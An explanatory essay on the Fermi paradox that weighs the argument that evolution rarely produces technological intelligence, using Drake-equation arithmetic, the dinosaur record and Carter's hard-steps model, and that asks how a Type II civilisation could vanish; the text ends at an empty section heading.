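# Does Rare Intelligence Explain the Fermi Paradox, and How Could a Type II Civilisation Disappear?

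## What the Fermi paradox asks

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent opportunities for civilisations to arise elsewhere in the universe and the absence of any evidence of them. The Milky Way holds about a hundred billion stars and is roughly ten billion years old. *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review by Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), notes that astronomers have discovered over 6,000 planets outside the Solar System, and that three quarters of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable region, by one definition, are older than the Sun. Technological civilisations (societies of organisms or machines whose technology could in principle be detected across interstellar distances) would therefore seem to have had many places and much time in which to appear, but no search has yet confirmed a sign of one.

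Some writers answer that evolution almost never produces technological intelligence, and point to the dinosaurs, which lived for some 160 million years without evolving it. Others think that civilisations do arise but die out early, stop spreading or go unnoticed. Early extinction is much more plausible for a society confined to one planet than for a Type II civilisation, which uses power on the scale of its star's whole output and might have settled other stars. Anyone who attributes the silence to extinction therefore has to explain how a civilisation of that size could disappear.

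### Where the question came from

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the question over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 and never published anything on it. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* prints letters gathered in 1984 and 1985 from his three surviving lunch companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the way to lunch, the group had talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon in which little green men stole the city's trash cans. The cartoon ran on 20 May 1950, which is the best evidence for the date of the lunch. Later, at the table, Fermi asked, as Konopinski remembered it, "But where is everybody?" The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Only York recalled that Fermi went on to estimate the chances of Earth-like planets, life, humans and high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago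 and many times.

The argument now named after Fermi comes from Hart (1975), *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. Hart started from what he called "Fact A", that no beings from outer space are on Earth now. Since a spacefaring civilisation would have spread through the Galaxy by now, he reasoned, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." He rejected four other explanations (space travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and did not stay) and concluded that humanity is probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

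Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects to both halves of the name. The phrase first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper that cited Hart's answer, and Gray holds that Fermi doubted interstellar travel and never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. The evidence for that reading is thin, because it relies on York's memory of the reasons Fermi gave for the lack of visitors: that interstellar flight is impossible, or not worth the effort, or that technological civilisation doesn't last long enough. York told Jones that he was hazy about those remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. Besides, the last reason is about lifetimes, not travel.

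Gray's objection to the word "paradox" is stronger. A paradox draws a contradiction from statements that all seem true. Hart assumes that extraterrestrials exist, infers that they would be here, and concludes from their absence that they don't exist. This is an ordinary refutation, and it holds only if interstellar travel is feasible, colonists fill the Galaxy quickly, Earth is among the worlds they settle, and they stay for millions or billions of years. Any of these could be false. The label has still had practical effects. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cut off the next year's funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), citing Frank Tipler, who had extended Hart's argument to self-replicating machines.

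### Births times lifetime

Stripped of the word "paradox", the puzzle is a gap between how many civilisations one expects to see and how many one does see. The usual tool for the expectation is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote to organise a meeting at Green Bank in 1961. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a string of factors (the share of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets for each, the shares on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear) and finally by a lifetime, L. Everything before L multiplies out to a single number, the rate at which civilisations arise. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, accordingly writes the equation with two terms:

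visible civilisations = rate at which they arise × visible lifetime

*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) compares the number of visible civilisations to the amount of a radioactive substance that a reactor keeps producing. Births add B civilisations a year. If N are visible and each stays visible for L years on average, N/L of them stop being visible each year. The number settles where gains equal losses, so N = B × L. By the same rule, if ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop holds five on average.

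Suppose one civilisation arises in the Galaxy every million years and remains visible for 300,000 years. On average, 0.3 are then visible at any time, so most of the time there are none. If each remained visible for a billion years, the average would be 1,000. Kipping shows that if civilisations arise at random at a steady average rate, and each runs the same risk of ending in every year, the number visible at any time follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that none are visible is then exp(−N), where N is the average number.

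| Births in the Galaxy | Visible lifetime | Mean number visible | Chance that none is visible | Births in 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million years | 300,000 years | 0.3 | 74% | 10,000 |
| 1 per million years | 1 billion years | 1,000 | practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 per 3.3 billion years | 1 billion years | 0.3 | 74% | 3 |

A Galaxy that once had ten thousand short-lived civilisations would look the same from Earth as one that has only ever had three long-lived ones. We therefore cannot tell from silence alone whether civilisations rarely arise or are visible only briefly.

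The lack of detections may also reflect too little searching. The expected number of detections is the birth rate of visible civilisations times their lifetime times the share of them that searches so far would have caught. If 1,000 are visible and the searches would have caught one in ten thousand, the expected number is 0.1, and astronomers would have had about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Vidal and colleagues call Hart's reasoning flawed because nobody has searched systematically for most kinds of probe or trace.

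The lifetime in the formula, L, is the time during which others could detect the civilisation. It may be much shorter than the life of the society if, say, the society gives up radio, or it may be longer. Vidal and colleagues define L as the average lifetime of any technosignature, meaning any observable sign of technology, because some signs would last longer than the civilisations that made them. Carbon tetrafluoride, an industrial gas, for example, stays in Earth's atmosphere for about 50,000 years.

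The formula also assumes a steady state. *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* (2017) points out that no evidence justifies this assumption, and that if civilisations appeared in a burst, the true number could differ substantially from the birth rate times the lifetime. Stars formed faster when the Galaxy was young, so the birth rate of civilisations has probably changed too. Kipping defends a constant rate only over roughly the last 100 million years. That is long enough for a lifetime of 300,000 years but too short for one of a billion, so the 1,000 in the table is a rough figure. The product also has no upper limit. If L is long enough, it gives more civilisations than there are stars, a problem that *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) aims to fix. The missing limit makes little difference when the number of civilisations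 is small, as it would be if the sky really is empty.

### Power, swarms and waste heat

How easy a civilisation is to detect depends largely on how much power it uses. In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by energy consumption. His Type I used about 4 × 10^12 watts, his estimate for humanity at the time. Type II used about 4 × 10^26 watts, the output of the Sun, and Type III about 4 × 10^37 watts, the output of a hundred billion Suns. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) estimates that humanity's total energy supply averaged 1.9 × 10^13 watts in 2025. A Type II civilisation has about twenty trillion times as much.

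Following a suggestion of the astronomer Carl Sagan, later writers turned the three types into a continuous index, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts. Each whole step is a factor of ten billion. Humanity stands at 0.73 and the Sun's output at 2.06. (Vidal and colleagues set the Sun's output at exactly 2 and get 0.67 for humanity in 2021. The gap is mostly one of convention.)

Kardashev ranked civilisations to estimate how strong a radio transmitter each could run. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) goes back to the original paper and finds that it includes Type II because ordinary radio astronomy could detect such a civilisation if it put its 4 × 10^26 watts into a coded signal sent in all directions. Type II and Type III civilisations would transmit, and societies like ours would listen. The popular ladder of progress, on which Type I means mastery of all the sunlight that strikes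 a planet, came later. A civilisation with a star's worth of power need not broadcast any of it, so radio silence is weak evidence against Type II civilisations.

Heat is much harder to suppress. Dyson argued in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) that growth would drive an industrial species to surround its star. He estimated that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. Jupiter could supply the material. Its mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough for habitats and machinery. Dismantling the planet would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption that growth would continue for that long is a guess about behaviour.

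Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, as he explained after many readers pictured a solid sphere (Wright, 2020). A rigid shell would not stay in place, because the star's pull on its parts cancels out and nothing holds it centred. Dyson's version is usually called a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors or habitats that together intercept much of a star's light.

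However the swarm uses the light, it must eventually radiate the energy away as infrared waste heat, or it would keep getting hotter. A swarm that catches all the Sun's light at twice the Earth's distance and radiates it outward would settle at about 277 K, a few degrees above the freezing point of water. It would emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 microns, while sunlight peaks near half a micron. Astronomers would therefore see a star with too much infrared for its type, called an infrared excess, or, if the swarm were complete, an infrared source with no visible star. Dyson warned that such an excess would not prove intelligence, and warm dust around a star produces much the same effect.

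### Three ways to disappear

The word "disappear" can refer to different events for a Type II civilisation. Collisions may grind down its swarm of collectors, or the owners may dismantle it, so that the infrared excess fades while the people or machines carry on. The society at one star may die out and leave its collectors in orbit, still warm and visible for as long as they hold together. Or the whole lineage may die out at every star it reached.

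Only the loss of the structure shortens the visible lifetime directly. When a society dies, its visible lifetime continues for as long as its works survive without repair. If its swarm outlasts it by a million years, those years count towards the civilisation's lifetime in the formula. Extinction of the lineage is the hardest of the three to bring about, because something must reach every settlement, meaning every self-sustaining community that could survive the loss of all the others.

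Settlement also makes civilisations harder to count. Vidal and colleagues ask what a civilisation's lifetime means once it has founded colonies, some of which go extinct while others change so much that they lose any link with the parent. The simplest method is to count the parent and its colonies as one lineage with one birth, whose visible lifetime lasts until the last sign at its last star has faded. A catastrophe at the home star then barely alters the lifetime of a lineage with a hundred settled systems, so extinction can explain the silence only if it usually comes before settlement begins or strikes every system at once.

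### Reasoning from nothing

Arguments about the Fermi paradox often rely on things that have not happened, such as a disaster that has not struck or a search that has found nothing. Two small formulas show how much evidence such an absence provides.

Take an event that is equally likely in every year, with a mean waiting time of τ years. The chance of escaping it in any one year is about 1 − 1/τ, and over t years the chances multiply to

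chance that it has not happened = exp(−t/τ)

If a fatal hazard strikes once every 100 million years on average, a civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving 10 million years, a 37% chance of surviving 100 million, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a billion. Kipping's exponential lifetimes come from this assumption of constant risk. The assumption is convenient but often wrong. A young society might run risks that an older one has learned to avoid, so its risk would fall with age.

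The companion formula is the zero-count bound. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives the largest p that a run of failures leaves reasonably open, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for large n is close to

p ≤ 3/n, at 95% confidence

If astronomers examine 100 stars and find nothing, the share of stars with what they were looking for has an upper limit of about 3%. For 1,000 stars, the limit is 0.3%. The true share could be anything below the limit, including zero. These limits assume that the instrument would have detected every case. If it would have detected only one in four, 100 stars count as 25 and the limit rises to about 12%. With a single star, the limit is 95%, so one failure rules out almost nothing.

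The same 5% test applies to waiting times. If an event has not occurred in T years, its mean waiting time is probably longer than T/3. The test fails for any disaster that would have wiped out the observers, because nobody is left to record the cases in which it struck.

If a search of the Galaxy would have caught every visible civilisation and found none, the test limits the mean number visible to about three. If civilisations stay visible for 300,000 years, that allows at most one birth every 100,000 years. If they stay visible for a billion years, it allows at most three births every billion years, a rate about 3,300 times lower. If the search would have caught only one civilisation in a thousand, both birth-rate limits are a thousand times higher.

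## The case that evolution rarely produces intelligence

How often civilisations arise depends largely on how often a planet with life evolves a species that can build detectable technology. Earth is the only planet with life that anyone has studied. People who think evolution almost never produces such a species point out that it has happened only once on Earth, recently and on one continent.

### Simpson and the accidents of history

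The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made the classic case in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (1964). He estimated four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that this life evolves in a predictable way, and that it eventually leads to humanoids, meaning any organisms with intelligence comparable to ours. He thought the chance of suitable planets was fair and the chance of humanoids almost negligible, and he judged the product of all four not much greater than zero.

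Vakoch (2013), in *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis*, traces this pessimism to the theory of evolution that Simpson had helped to build. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply variation at random, and only variants that suit the environment at the time spread. Each species therefore depends on all the ancestors and environments before it, and if an early event had gone differently, every later species would be different, including ours. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky argued that even if another planet had every species that lived on Earth in the Eocene, which ended about 34 million years ago, humans would evolve there only if the same mutations and the same selection recurred across some 50,000 genes.

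This is a convincing argument that humans will not evolve twice, which few people dispute, but it is much weaker as an argument about intelligence in general. A given bridge hand turns up about once in 635 billion deals, yet seven hands in ten contain an ace. Our species is like a particular hand, but technological intelligence might be like holding an ace. Mayr and Sagan (1996) disagree on this point in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Sagan held that the search is for any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope. Many unlikely evolutionary routes might lead to such a creature, and their combined probability could be substantial.

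The anthropologist Irven DeVore, in Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*, quotes Simpson's argument that the causes of our own appearance were "so extremely special, so very long continued, so incredibly intricate" that beings we could talk to are extremely unlikely anywhere within reach. But that describes only the route evolution took on Earth, and Simpson had no way to count other routes that might lead to intelligence. Vakoch notes that the geneticist H. J. Muller agreed with Simpson about the role of accident but still thought intelligence was a natural product of evolution.

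### Things that evolved once

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had better evidence, because he compared intelligence with other traits. Eyes, by his count, evolved at least 40 times in unrelated lineages, while high intelligence evolved once. In the debate with Sagan, he pointed out that of 60 to 80 early animal lineages, only the chordates (the group that includes the vertebrates) led to high intelligence. Among the vertebrates only the mammals did, and among some 24 orders of mammals only the primates. Assuming that 30 million species are alive now and that a species lasts about 100,000 years, Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have existed since life began, of which one founded a civilisation.

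He offered two possible reasons. Natural selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of species survive without it. Or high intelligence may be very hard to evolve. Brains use a great deal of energy, and according to one theory, human brains could grow larger only after mothers had left the trees and had their arms free to carry helpless infants.

Sagan replied that Mayr "cannot have it both ways". If Earth is a fair sample, a typical planet has enormous numbers of species, and one of them becomes technological with billions of years to spare. Otherwise, the figure of one in 50 billion does not apply to other planets. The arithmetic supports Sagan, because a chance of one in 50 billion per species, on a planet that produces 50 billion species, gives about one success per planet. The total number of species hardly affects this result. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astrophysicist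 Charles Lineweaver estimates that about 100 million species have ever lived, and a chance of one in 100 million per species would still give about one success per planet.

Sagan's estimate was no firmer than Mayr's. He guessed that a planet has a roughly even chance of producing technical intelligence by the age of 5 billion years and is close to certain to do so by 10 billion, extrapolating from the 4.6 billion years it took on Earth. Observers like us exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so Earth's single success is poor evidence that a typical planet succeeds. In the end, Mayr did not deny that intelligent extraterrestrials may exist. He said he was calculating the chance of finding them by available means.

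Eyes are the strongest evidence both for and against Mayr's case, because they raise the question of why some traits recur and others do not. In 2019 the palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich proposed an answer in The Conversation's *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*. He accepts that convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, is common. Australia had a marsupial wolf and still has marsupial moles, and birds, bats and pterosaurs each evolved flight. But all the cases he surveys come from animals with muscles, guts and nerves, a body plan that evolved once. Longrich lists seven innovations that he thinks each happened once: the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence. The later ones depended on earlier ones, so a planet needs all the earlier steps to produce intelligence.

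If each of the seven has a 10% chance of evolving, all seven evolve on one habitable planet in 10 million. At 1% each, they do so on one in 100 trillion. On the generous assumption that each of the Galaxy's hundred billion stars has a habitable planet, the 10% figure gives 10,000 intelligent species over the Galaxy's history, which would be consistent with our seeing no others only if civilisations were visible briefly. The 1% figure gives one such species per thousand galaxies. Longrich measured neither percentage and offers both as illustrations, but the choice between them determines whether the calculation gives a populated Galaxy or an empty one.

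It is also unclear whether life elsewhere needs the same seven steps. In *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022), Lineweaver objects to calculations that use the transitions in our ancestry as a general model. He compares this to estimating when the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, will happen on other planets. He is a pessimist himself, and concludes that we have no reason to expect these transitions elsewhere. But his objection leaves their probability unknown, so it doesn't show that they are rare.

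A count of one is also weak evidence of rarity because the first technological species can prevent others from evolving. The first animal with eyes did not stop other animals from evolving them, but humans spread over nearly the whole planet within about 100,000 years and now have the power to end the prospects of any rival. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) suggests that humans may have done this to our close relatives, and that Earth might otherwise have had two human-like species at once. The first technological species would therefore count one success whether such species take 50 million years to evolve or 50 billion.

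So the number of times intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence of how likely it is, and the time it took to evolve is stronger evidence. In an exchange printed by Scientific American, the biologist Richard Dawkins took a middle view. He argued that humanoids are fairly improbable, because if they were inevitable they should have appeared on Earth more than once, but he thought this was far from enough to show that the universe has only one such species.

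### The dinosaurs' 160 million years

The popular version of the argument is based on how long evolution took to produce a technological species. Non-avian dinosaurs lived for about 160 million years, in many lineages and on every continent, and left no sign of technology. Mammals have largely dominated the land for the 66 million years since, and only one lineage has developed technology.

If the dinosaurs' 160 million years count as a single trial, and technological intelligence has a mean waiting time of T million years, the chance that it does not appear in that time is exp(−160/T).

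| Mean waiting time | Chance of no success in 160 million years | Chance of success within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0.20 | practically certain |
| 500 million years | 0.73 | 86% |
| 10 billion years | 0.98 | 10% |

By the 5% test, the dinosaurs' failure to produce a technological species rules out mean waits shorter than about 53 million years. This is enough to refute the view that large land animals soon produce such a species. It barely separates a mean wait of 500 million years from one of 10 billion, since the dinosaurs were likely to fail in either case. Someone who initially thought those two values equally likely should now give about 42% to the first and 58% to the second. Yet the two values have opposite consequences for the Fermi paradox. If the mean wait is 500 million years, most planets that kept large animals for a billion years would produce a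 technological species, whereas only one in ten would if it is 10 billion.

The evolution of intelligence in mammals complicates the argument further. If the mean wait for intelligence is 500 million years, the probability that it fails to evolve during the dinosaurs' 160 million years and then evolves within the next 66 million is about 9%. If the mean wait is 10 billion years, the probability is about 0.6%. Taken at face value, the full record therefore favours the shorter wait by about 14 to 1. People usually set the mammals' success aside because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to make the calculation. This is a good reason, but people who cite the dinosaurs as evidence of rarity seldom mention that their argument depends on it.

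The result also depends on the starting date. Counting from the first dinosaurs to the first humans gives about 226 million years without success and a shortest plausible wait of 75 million. Counting from the rise of complex life on land, about 400 million years ago, raises the shortest plausible wait to 133 million. But the formula assumes a constant chance per year, and the chance was probably close to zero for the earliest land animals, which had tiny brains. If intelligence needs some earlier development that the dinosaurs lacked, their 160 million years are evidence of how long that development takes, but little evidence of how long the last step takes.

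### Separate continents as separate trials

Lineweaver uses Earth's history to ask whether evolution tends towards intelligence at all. He named the belief that it does the "Planet of the Apes" hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which apes take over the role of humans after a nuclear war. Frank Drake held a version of it. He told Lineweaver that brains had grown steadily through the fossil record in all kinds of animal.

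Lineweaver replies that this trend comes from choosing the trait after the fact. Someone who traced the elephant's long nose back through its ancestors would find noses getting steadily shorter, and might conclude that evolution favours long noses, even though most other lineages kept noses of about the same size. Humans chose brain size because theirs is extreme, and Lineweaver argues that relative brain size stayed about the same in most lineages that split from ours. He also asks who occupied the niche for intelligence a billion years ago, if such a niche existed.

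Isolated landmasses offer a limited test of whether evolution tends to produce intelligence. OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022) reports Lineweaver's favourite example, Australia, whose land animals evolved apart from the rest of the world for 55 to 100 million years without producing a primate or anything like a human. New Zealand had almost no land mammals, and its dominant plant-eater was the moa, a ten-foot bird (WPSU, 2017). These cases count against a strong, universal trend towards intelligence, but they are weak evidence of how long it usually takes to evolve. If technological intelligence took 500 million years on average to evolve on a continent like Australia, the chance of seeing none there in 55 to 100 million years would still be 82% to 90%.

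Combining trials seems to give stronger evidence that intelligence is rare. Suppose dinosaurs on three separate continents each had 160 million years to develop technology. If the mean wait were 500 million years per continent, the chance that all three would fail is only 38%. With ten continents or ten independent lineages, that chance falls to 4%, and the shortest plausible mean wait for each rises to about 530 million years, from 53 million with a single trial.

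This strengthens the claim that any one continent or lineage is unlikely to produce intelligence, but not the claim that any one planet is. A planet with ten continents has ten chances at once, so if the mean wait on each is 530 million years, the first success comes after 53 million on average, the same as the original limit. Mayr's 50 billion species have the same problem, because dividing Earth into more trials lowers the chance per trial and raises the number of trials per planet by the same factor. The extra trials matter only for planets with fewer continents or lineages than Earth.

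It is doubtful in any case that the continents were independent of one another. They formed a single landmass when dinosaurs first appeared and broke apart while dinosaurs were dominant. Marsupials reached Australia from the Americas, so its mammals did not start from scratch. Smaller landmasses also support fewer individuals and therefore fewer useful variations. On Madagascar, according to OpenMind, lack of space prevented large plant-eaters and carnivores from evolving, so it is not surprising that intelligence did not evolve there.

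Lineweaver himself makes the most serious objection to treating lineages as independent, although he uses it against the other side. Animals that evolved eyes separately had been apart for only about 500 million of life's 4,000 million years. Before that they shared ancestors, from which they inherited the same genes for light-sensitive proteins and for building heads. Their repeated successes are therefore weak evidence about life that began separately, and by the same reasoning so are their repeated failures. If every dinosaur inherited some limit on brain growth from a common ancestor, a thousand species of dinosaur amount to close to one trial.

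Lineweaver argues further that if nothing else on Earth is like us, nothing elsewhere will be, since all our nearest relatives live here. This would follow if closer relatives were always more alike, but the marsupial wolf looked more like a wolf than like a kangaroo, its much closer relative. Lineweaver can attribute this to the biology that wolves and marsupial wolves inherited from a common ancestor, but he can't show that unrelated life would lack an equivalent. He also concedes that the first animals with heads might have prevented others from evolving them, and he supports radio searches because he may be wrong.

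### Would we know about an earlier industry?

All these calculations assume that no earlier species on Earth built an industrial civilisation. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked how we could tell. They define an industrial civilisation as one that harnesses external energy sources on a global scale, as humans have done for about 300 years. The hypothesis is named after a race of intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*.

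Bones and machines would be poor evidence of an earlier civilisation on Earth. For all the dinosaurs that ever lived, there are only a few thousand nearly complete specimens, or a handful of individuals for every 100,000 years. A species that lasted only as long as ours has so far could be missing from the fossil record. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of any ancient land surface. The oldest large surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. The sea floor preserves little from before about 170 million years ago, because older ocean crust has sunk back into the mantle. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would probably not find objects or fossils from a civilisation older than about 4 million years.

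They therefore looked for chemical traces. Burning fossil fuel releases carbon that is low in the isotope carbon-13, and sediments preserve the change. Industry also warms the climate, alters the nitrogen in the sea and sends unusual amounts of metals down rivers. Mud builds up on the deep sea floor at a few centimetres per thousand years, so the traces of all industry so far would fit into a layer about a centimetre thick, which burrowing animals would blur.

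Natural events can leave sediment layers similar to those left by industry. At the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the planet by 5 to 7°C, and many of the sediment changes match in direction and rough size those that humans are causing. Volcanic activity probably caused the release by forcing magma into rocks rich in organic matter. The event seems to have begun more slowly than the current one, over perhaps as much as 5,000 years, but geologists can rarely time an onset to within a few centuries in sediments that old. A carbon signal alone therefore can't show that an industry caused it.

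Some traces would be harder to attribute to natural causes. Plastics and other synthetic molecules might persist in sediment, although nobody knows for how long. A large nuclear war would leave plutonium-244, whose only natural source is exploding stars. Its half-life is about 81 million years, so more than half of any that settled on the sea floor when the dinosaurs died out would still be there. But a species without plastics or nuclear weapons would leave neither trace. Vidal and colleagues also suggest looking for signs of ancient large-scale mining, and searching around the times of mass extinctions in case an industry or a war caused one.

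Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that any earlier civilisation existed, and they warn that an imagined one could explain almost any odd rock layer. But the lack of evidence is a weaker argument against one than it looks, because geologists could have missed a short-lived industry. If they would have noticed only one in four, the dinosaur record would rule out mean waits below about 13 million years instead of 53 million.

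That adjustment applies to industries that lasted centuries. Schmidt and Frank point out that a longer-lived society would probably have had to become sustainable and so might leave a fainter trace per year, which makes even a long-lived one hard to rule out. For the Fermi paradox, though, a vanished industry of this kind would count as a civilisation that arose but was visible only very briefly. Even if several dinosaur species had each burned coal for a few hundred years, they would have added almost nothing to the number of civilisations a distant astronomer could see.

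## The case from the timing of life on Earth

Earth provides only one example of intelligence evolving, even if we count its species or continents as separate trials, but the timing of that example is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we appeared surprisingly late in the period when Earth can support us. He proposed that this is because intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than any planet stays habitable.

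### Carter's argument

Carter compared three lengths of time. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, which he took as the time available. Humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old. The third, which nobody knows, is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on an Earth-like planet if nothing cut the process short.

If the average time for intelligence to evolve were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, say 100 million years, intelligence should have appeared while Earth was young. If the two times were about the same, that would be a coincidence, because the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, and Carter saw no reason for them to match. He concluded that the average is much longer. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence before their star makes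 them uninhabitable. On the few that do, it seldom appears in the first few per cent of the time available, because that would take even more luck.

The date when intelligence appeared on Earth is strong evidence against quick evolution, but it barely counts against a mean wait roughly as long as the habitable window. Suppose a single random event produces intelligence, Earth's habitable window lasts 5.5 billion years, and the event happened after 4.5 billion. Among planets where it happens in time, an extremely long mean wait makes our date about 16 times as probable as a mean wait of 1 billion years does, but only 1.6 times as probable as a mean wait of 4.5 billion years does. Carter set aside a rough match between the wait and the window because he thought it implausible from the start.

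### What our existence can tell us

Earth's own success does not refute Carter, because every observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) work out what our existence implies about how rare they are. If the universe has N suitable planets and each has a chance p of producing observers, the probability that observers exist somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million planets, observers are practically certain to exist whether p is one in two or one in a thousand, so our existence gives us no way to distinguish those values. If p were one in a billion, the probability would be only 0.1%. Our existence is therefore evidence only against values of p well below 1/N, and N may be enormous.

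A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Under this rule, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence is common. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues concede that the rule would reverse their conclusion, but they set it aside because it also practically guarantees that the universe is vast or infinite, whatever astronomers observe. Brewer and colleagues reject a closely related rule for a similar reason. Under that rule, a prisoner who knew nothing of astronomy could conclude from her own existence, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Most people who study the timing of evolution agree with them, but the dispute is unresolved, and Carter's conclusion depends on the outcome.

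### Chains of hard steps

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, transitions that would each take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007), he compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in only a dozen.

Suppose intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order within a window of length W. If a step has a mean wait τ much longer than W, the chance that it happens at some time in the window is about W/τ. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that all n events fall in the window, in any order. Only one of the n! possible orders is the right one, so

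chance of finishing ≈ Wⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

The chance of finishing by an earlier time t is likewise proportional to tⁿ, so among the planets that finish within the window, a fraction (t/W)ⁿ have finished by time t. The average finishing time is W × n/(n+1), which leaves W/(n+1) before the window closes.

The earlier steps are also W/(n+1) apart on average, however much they differ in difficulty. On a successful planet, a step with a mean wait of 100 trillion years takes no longer, on average, than one with a mean wait of 100 billion years, because both had to fit into the same window.

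If Earth's habitable window is 5.5 billion years long and 1 billion years are left, then 5.5/(n+1) = 1, where n is the number of hard steps. This gives n = 4.5, so the best estimate is four or five hard steps.

| Hard steps | Mean wait for each | Planets that finish within 5.5 billion years | Average time left on those planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 billion years | 1 in 165 | 1.8 billion years |
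| 2 | 500 billion years | 1 in 16,500 | 1.8 billion years |
| 5 | 50 billion years | 1 in 7.5 million | 0.9 billion years |
| 5 | 500 billion years | 1 in 750 billion | 0.9 billion years |

The time left after intelligence evolves depends on the number of hard steps, not on how hard they are, so the timing of our appearance is evidence only about the number. If every star in the Galaxy had a habitable planet, five steps averaging 50 billion years each would produce about 13,000 technological species over the Galaxy's history, while five steps averaging 500 billion years each would probably produce none. In both cases, any species that did evolve would appear about as late as we did.

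Even the number of steps is uncertain, because the dates on individual planets vary widely around the average. Our date is only about 2.2 times as probable with five steps as with one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report a calculation by David Waltham in which as many as 12 steps are compatible with our date at 95% confidence.

### Fitting the steps to Earth's history

In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about another 5 billion years, and estimated only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in about 1 billion years, so Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. He preferred six: the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction,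 large animals and civilisation.

Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist, used the model in 2008 to calculate when every step in the chain should occur, not only the last. For step m of n, the average date is W × m/(n+1). He found that four steps gave the best fit, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

These estimates depend on how long Earth will remain habitable. Graham, Halevy and Abbot recalculated this from the carbon cycle in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024). As the Sun brightens, rocks weather faster and draw carbon dioxide out of the air, which in older models starves plants within about a billion years. Newer estimates suggest that weathering responds less strongly to heat, and some plants can survive on less carbon dioxide than earlier studies assumed. Land plants might then last up to 1.86 billion more years before they overheat. Dividing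 the 4.4 billion years that have already passed by 1.86 gives 2.4, so Graham and colleagues suggest two or three hard steps. They add that a single step can be arbitrarily improbable, so fewer steps need not make intelligence common.

If the model is right, the steps should also be evenly spaced, and in Earth's history they seem to be. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright, lists life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens* as the five most popular candidates. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.9 billion that the formula gives for five steps, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

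The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The formula makes the gaps equal only on average over many planets. On any one planet, the gaps between five random steps should vary by about 0.8 billion years around their mean, but the gaps between the five candidates vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Earth's record is therefore more regular than the model predicts. One reason may be that some writers chose candidates partly for their even spacing, in which case the spacing cannot also confirm the choice.

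### How hard the steps might be

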